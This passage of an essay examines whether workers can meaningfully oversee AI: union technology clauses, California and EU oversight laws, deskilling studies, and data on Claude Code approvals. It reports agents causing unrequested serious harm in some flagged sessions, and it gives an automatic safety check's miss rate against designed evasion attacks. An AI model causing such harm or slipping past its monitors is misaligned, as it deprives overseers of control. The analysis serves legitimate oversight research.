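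In January 2026, after Hyundai had announced plans to put humanoid robots in its American factory from 2028, the union representing its South Korean car workers warned that none would enter its members' plants without an agreement. The union was asking for a veto, which would give it something to trade. New York's typographers gave up their veto for pensions and lifetime jobs, but a union could also ask for training and a stop button.

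### Notice that led to changes

The best reported results come from hotels and casinos. UNITE HERE, which represents hospitality workers in the United States and Canada, decided in 2018 not to bargain over one device at a time. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) describes the clause the union won instead. Employers must give up to six months' notice of new technology, explain what it does, and negotiate before introducing it, even mid-contract. They must pay for training, and any new jobs the technology creates stay with the union's members. That last rule guards against what happened to the stonecutters, who lost the new machine work to outsiders. About two-thirds of the union's members now have rights of this kind.

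Las Vegas housekeepers planned their own routes from a paper list until hotels gave them an app that assigned one room at a time and put important guests first. They then had to push their heavy carts back along corridors they had already covered. The housekeepers gathered data on their own work and won back the right to choose the order of their rooms. This was a form of oversight, because they noticed and documented a system's bad instructions and regained the authority to correct them. Cocktail servers whose employers had installed automatic drink dispensers recorded the bartending they still had to do and won the largest arbitration awards in their union's history.

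Harrison's article in People's World, a left-wing newspaper, summarises the union's own report, and the union had an incentive to pick its successes. The report does not show how often notice made no difference. The housekeepers' case still involved more than a written promise, because their daily work changed.

### Where the unions lost

The Ontario Public Service Employees Union wanted hospitals to give notice whenever they expected to use AI, but an arbitration board refused the request on 17 August 2026. The board's award covered 14,000 health workers at 57 hospitals, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board thought the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI. The workers therefore kept some protection, but they may have to argue each time that new software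 counts as a technological change. Ontario's hospital workers cannot legally strike, so the union could not press the point further.

The experience of Yale University's clerical workers shows the limits of a notice clause. Under a 2022 memorandum, Yale must give 90 days' notice of technology that could substantially alter the work of members of their union, UNITE HERE Local 34. In late 2024 the university released Clarity, a platform that gives staff access to several commercial AI models. The union says that Yale never gave notice, and it has filed a grievance that may go to arbitration. Yale says that using AI is voluntary. Deminne (2026), in *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*, reports that managers pressed staff to use it and that some job advertisements now ask for AI skills.

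Yale then left posts empty when people retired or quit, rather than dismissing large numbers of staff. Local 34 calls this "passive automation". One member said she was doing work that three people used to do and used Clarity to cope. Tamera Sternberger, a program coordinator who used to spend weeks writing and revising appeals to donors, said her managers now produced them with AI while she moved equipment and set up rooms. The local's membership reached 4,112 in April 2025 and then fell sharply. Yale also paused hiring that summer to save money, so AI can't be the only cause of the drop. The union published its account during contract talks.

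Unfilled posts can weaken oversight even if nobody loses a job. Suppose three clerks each write 20 letters in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. Two leave and are not replaced, and AI drafts all 60 letters for the third. Even if she does nothing else all day, she has only eight minutes to read each letter, check the facts and correct it, and she has no fellow clerk to consult. If she stops writing letters herself, as Sternberger did, she will also gradually lose practice at the work she is supposed to judge.

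Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with one of its unions lets the university use AI "in its sole discretion" and does not promise the union advance notice. The union withdrew its own clause and gained the right to raise concerns in a committee. Harvard must still bargain over the effects of AI to the extent that federal labour law already requires.

The University of Toronto's staff did somewhat better. About 6,100 of them came close to striking in the autumn of 2026, after the university said it would save $20 million by not replacing people who left. Wexler (2026), in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*, reports that the settlement included more job protection and a letter of intent on AI. The letter recognises the need for training and for human judgement in reviewing employment decisions, and the university will monitor how AI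 affects administrative work. Careful monitoring may detect the kind of change that Local 34 had to reconstruct for itself.

### Which conditions the clauses protect

The table sorts these agreements by the five conditions for oversight to show where they are strong and weak. It covers only the disputes described here, which are not a random sample.

| Clause | Condition it mainly supports | Where workers have it | How common |
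|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Information | Hotels, Yale, Politico; Kaiser for tools that monitor workers | Common |
| Job guarantees | Presence | Kaiser, hotels, Toronto | Fairly common |
| Training | Skill | Hotels, Toronto, Kaiser | Fairly common, but seldom specific |
| Consent before use | Authority | Screenwriters for their own use of AI; actors for digital copies | Rare |
| Right to override | Authority | Kaiser "as appropriate"; Las Vegas housekeepers for the order of rooms | Rare |
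| Protection from discipline for overriding | Authority | None | Absent |
| Limit on how much one person must check | Time | None | Absent |

Advance notice may be the most common provision because employers give up the least by agreeing to it. It also helps less than it seems to, since workers who know a tool is coming still don't learn from the notice what it is doing on a given day once it is in use. Job guarantees keep people in place, but a job can continue after the work that made it valuable is gone, as firemen on diesel locomotives found.

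Time is the most neglected condition for human oversight. Dockworkers and New York's typographers won limits on how many machines one person had to watch. An equivalent rule for office work might cap the number of AI drafts one person has to approve in an hour. This cap would be harder to write, because a draft can take ten seconds or an hour to check. But a contract could keep checking time from counting against a worker's productivity targets.

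Protection from discipline matters because overriding a machine is often risky for the worker. A nurse who follows the AI when it is wrong can cite its recommendation, but if she overrides it and is wrong, she can cite only her own judgement. She may then find it safer to follow the AI even when she thinks it is probably mistaken. Without protection, a right to override may go largely unused.

### What employers object to

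Employers say that AI changes too fast for contract language and that nobody yet knows its effects, an argument Wexler also found among Canadian employers. Kaiser's managers wanted to buy and install tools quickly to keep up with competitors. Some privately told the researchers that existing joint committees had produced little, so they saw no reason to expect more from another one. LRI Online's *The AI Bargaining Wave Is Hitting Healthcare. Are You Ready?* (2026), written for employers, describes AI clauses as a template that a union wins at a few hospitals, makes standard and then uses to recruit members.

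The unions at Kaiser replied that delay comes from leaving workers out, and gave examples of tools the company had bought before consulting the people who would use them. Managers accepted that moving too quickly could lead to expensive rework. The unions' argument is plausible, and the FAA's late and costly redesign of STARS for air traffic controllers supports it. But negotiators on both sides at Kaiser relied on anecdotes rather than measurements, and consultation can also delay the introduction of a good tool.

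The objection about speed also applies more to some clauses than others. A rule that names a particular product will soon be out of date, but one that protects workers who override a recommendation in good faith still applies when the model changes. Critics are right that unions copy successful demands from one another, but that doesn't affect whether a given clause helps anyone catch an error.

In November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. It argues that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs and need unions to act on what they see. It urges Congress to pass the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would make it easier to form unions and bargain. The bill would not by itself require employers to negotiate over who may override a machine.

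### California's new laws

Most American workers have no union contract, so legislation could reach many more of them than bargaining. California went furthest in 2026. Its unions backed nine AI bills and told Governor Gavin Newsom that his response would affect their support if he ran for president. On 30 September he signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health workers (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*).

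The best known is California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. HR Dive reported that Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 because it put unfocused notice requirements on businesses that used even "the most innocuous tools". The new bill passed the Assembly 53–14 and the Senate 28–10, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. An employer may no longer rely solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on AI, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as personnel files or colleagues' reviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which cites CNBC. The worker must get written notice and the name of a person who can explain the decision.

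This gives the reviewer better information than a score on a screen. Much will depend on the word "primarily", because an employer can say that a manager made the decision and AI only helped. The reported requirements also set no minimum time for each case. A reviewer confirming dozens of dismissals in an afternoon could comply and still miss one based on a faulty record.

Another of the new laws requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). It probably wouldn't cover a case like Yale's, where people leave one at a time. A rule for lawyers does more to preserve skill. It bars them from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, so they will keep practising the work they need to understand to check a machine's version.

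SB 947 protects workers from a machine's decisions, while the health bills concerned workers who have to question a machine's advice. As Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains, the governor signed AB 1979, which lets clinicians use their professional judgement when AI tools are used in a patient's care. He vetoed AB 2575, which dealt with protection for clinicians who override such tools and with responsibility when they don't. He also vetoed SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result.

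Clinicians in California have a legal right to disagree with an AI tool, but not the specific protection from retaliation that AB 2575 would have given them. Other employment laws or a union contract may help a nurse whose manager punishes her for disagreeing. The California Nurses Association could now ask Kaiser to include the same protection in their contract.

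## What overseeing AI agents asks of workers

A nurse who overrides an AI tool usually rejects a single recommendation. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task, so the person supervising it also has to decide which actions to review. Much of the data on how people do this comes from Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

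The worker describes the task and may ask for a plan first. The agent then reads files, edits them and runs commands on the worker's computer. In its most cautious mode, it waits for the worker's approval before each edit or command. At the end, the worker reads the result, often as a list of changed lines with the agent's summary. The worker can interrupt at any time to correct or stop the agent.

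A machinist at a tape-controlled lathe had a similar job. He watched a cut that somebody else had planned and could slow or stop it. A bad cut often made a noise, and he could check the finished part with a gauge, whereas an agent's mistakes can look like good work. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to total her department's unpaid invoices, and it adds the refunds instead of subtracting them, then returns a tidy spreadsheet with a well-written covering note. She will catch the error only if she knows roughly what the total should be or checks the entries herself.

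Agents can also produce work faster than people can read it. If an agent changes 1,500 lines of code in 45 minutes and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, the review takes three and three-quarter hours. By contrast, a machinist could usually measure a part in less time than the lathe took to cut it.

The machinist also tended to know more about cutting metal than the programmer did, whereas an agent may be better at the task than its overseer. Suppose an agent answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a worker answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 140 times, and the worker will be right in only 45 of those, so a worker who overrode the agent whenever they disagreed would make the results worse. But the disagreements include 45 of the agent's 50 mistakes, so they are worth a second look. This works only if the worker forms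 an opinion before seeing the agent's answer.

### How often people say no

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every command or file change unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying attention to what they approved. Many turned the prompts off. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The figures do not show how many interruptions corrected a mistake.

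In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing step-by-step approval with an automatic check as the default for individuals and small teams. A second AI model reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence that users were approving without thinking. They also rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they were not approving everything by reflex.

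Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

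The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when agents run for longer without stopping. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

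Still, the planted-command test is unusually direct evidence about oversight. Most of the testers approved the command even though they were present, could read it on the screen and had the authority to refuse it.

### Do experts get worse?

The most widely cited evidence that AI weakens experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using software to mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics used the software only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations in the three months before it arrived with unaided ones in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4%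 of the 648 after. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

The study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, it still found that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they search for growths. A seasonal change could also explain some of the fall, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

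The doctors may have begun to search the screen differently rather than lost their skill, since three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. If that habit carried over to days without the software, a reminder to search the whole picture might be enough, without retraining.

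A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
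|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, plausible effects range from a 24% fall in the odds to a 12% rise, so a modest decline is possible. The trial also would not have detected a loss of skill at spotting the smallest growths, which make up much of what the software helps doctors find. The experienced doctors found no more with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Together, the two studies give reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but they don't establish that AI generally makes experts worse.

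### Learning with an assistant

The evidence is more consistent for people who are still learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research programme, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without AI. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks and scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap the study reports as 17%.

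The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer needs most. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four programmers who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the difference may exist because more curious programmers learned more.

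Shen and Tamkin's assistant answered questions in a chat window, while Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent that edited the code itself. They randomly gave 54 computing students either this agent or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, and asked them to build a small web game. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, even though they could review every change and read the agent's summaries. Students who accepted its changes automatically tended to understand least. With the agent, weak programmers produced games as good as those of strong ones, so a manager could not have told from the finished games alone who was fit to check the work.

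*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in larger experiments with 1,222 people. In one, participants worked on fractions for about 15 minutes, some of them with an AI that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. People who had used it solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants were not paid more for correct answers, so some of the gap may reflect lost motivation instead of lost ability.

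AI assistance can also mislead employers about what their staff can do. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, found that people did better with AI than they later did on their own.

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that they do not establish a lasting loss of skill. The longer-term evidence is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose pattern of practice suggested reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, but the study found no such link among users who had reached elite contests. The best programmers may use AI to practise more, or they may have become the best because they like working problems out.

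### Who will be the next overseers?

Companies that give beginners' tasks to AI agents may not train enough people to supervise those agents later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that after generative AI spread in late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. By July 2025, employment of software developers in that age group was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

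Other things besides AI changed in those years. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, then cut back because interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for shocks to individual firms and leaving out technology companies, so these explanations are less likely to account for all of it. The railroads also protected their experienced men and stopped hiring firemen, and a few years later the union warned of a shortage of engineers.

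Juniors who do get a job may learn less from their colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports on interviews with junior developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, they took questions about how to write code to AI instead of to senior staff. They still asked seniors about business rules and the overall design of the software. This could be a good use of seniors' time, but it gives them fewer chances to notice what a junior hasn't understood. One developer felt they would "never be as experienced" as someone who grew up without AI.

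Software companies collect detailed records of what people do with AI, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such records show how people use the skills they already have much better than whether they are gaining new ones. A company could see output rise for years while fewer people learned the skills needed to review AI's work.

### When a computer checks the proof

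Mathematicians can check proofs that nobody could read in full. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step. If an AI wrote a proof 10 million lines long, a person who read a line every five seconds for 1,800 hours a year would need almost eight years to finish it. A computer can check it far sooner.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted and that the proof relies on no unwarranted assumptions. This takes expertise but far less reading, so mathematicians can have enough time to do it properly.

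Having a correct proof does not mean that anyone understands why the theorem is true. Oversight still requires someone who understands the subject well enough to judge whether the next formal statement matches what mathematicians intend.

Few other workplaces could copy this arrangement. A programmer can write tests that catch some of an agent's mistakes, but nobody can state in Lean what makes a good answer to a frightened patient. People still have to judge an agent's finished work when they can't define a correct result in advance.

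### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act directly regulates oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but one that only writes software usually would not. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that provides a high-risk system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The company must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

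*Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

These articles cover presence, skill, information and authority, but they are weakest on time. Employers must also give overseers the "necessary support", which could include time, but the law sets no minimum time for each decision and no limit on how many decisions one person reviews. It also doesn't require overseers to practise working without the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the rules on automation bias focus on providers, although the workplace can also cause people to over-rely on a machine. They also argue that a duty to make people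 aware of a bias will be hard to enforce.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. According to the annotated text of *Article 26*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It also weakened a general duty on employers, who must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The Act allows collective agreements that are better for workers, so a union could bargain for the time limits that the law lacks.

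### The overseer as a crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish warned that people can be blamed for the failures of a system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. In one of Elish's cases, the crash of Air France Flight 447, public attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

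The courts eventually treated that crash differently, convicting Air France and Airbus almost 17 years after it happened. Someone who approves an AI agent's bad payment is unlikely to get a comparable investigation.

Step-by-step approval suits an employer who wants somebody to blame, because the software records who approved each step and when. If a command deletes a customer's data, the employer can identify the worker who allowed it. Anthropic's test suggests that six out of seven people might have done the same. An employer who knows this and still relies on approvals can blame the worker but gets little protection from harmful commands. The worker's position is worse if the employer also measures how quickly he handles requests.

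### Which remedies are likely to work?

Automatic checks have the strongest evidence for catching dangerous commands. In Anthropic's test, the check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands and the testers caught only six of those, so adding a person raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. This suggests that people reading a stream of requests catch few of the dangerous commands that an automatic check misses. But the commands in the test were obviously dangerous, and an automatic check may do less well when an action is harmless in itself and wrong only because the agent misunderstood the task. Even after Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to get past it.

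If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code also goes back to asking the user to decide. The user then has to judge the most troublesome sessions after losing the habit of judging ordinary ones, which is the problem Bainbridge described in 1983. It would help if the software explained what it had blocked and why before asking for a decision.

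People may do more good by reviewing an agent's plans than by reviewing single commands. A plan is short, comes before any damage is done, and concerns what the worker wants, which the worker knows better than the agent does. The high rejection rate for plans shows that users read them more critically than single commands, though users may have rejected many plans because they changed their minds, not because the agent made a mistake.

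The Polish study suggests that regular unaided practice isn't always enough to preserve skill. Its doctors worked without AI on some days throughout the period, and their detection rate still fell. Practice may need feedback, so that people learn what they missed. For beginners, the order of work probably matters more. They could try a problem first and ask for hints before answers. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) tests a stricter rule, under which novices must explain the AI's code before they can add it to their program. They later repair a planted fault in their own code without AI, which is a much better test of an overseer than whether the program ran the first time.

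Employers could plant errors in ordinary work too. If ten reviewers each got one harmless planted fault a week, the employer would have about 500 results in a year, enough to measure a catch rate of 14% to within about three percentage points. It would also learn whether the rate fell late in a shift or when the workload rose. Workers would have good reason to resist if managers used the results to discipline individuals, a concern familiar to the housekeepers and nurses who fought over monitoring. A union could ask for results to be reported only for the whole group, and for the right to see them.

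None of these measures gives reviewers more time, so employers also have to decide what to leave unread. Suppose a clerk has two hours to check 60 letters drafted by AI. She can skim each for two minutes, or pick eight at random and spend 15 minutes on each. If one draft in ten contains the same kind of error and a careful check always reveals it, she has a 57% chance of finding it on the first day and about a 99% chance within a five-day week. Somebody can then correct the cause. Sampling does not protect the customers who received the other bad letters, so it suits work that the employer can put right afterwards. A reviewer needs time to check each payment, deletion or change to a patient's treatment before it happens. Anthropic gives similar advice about its own automatic check, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.
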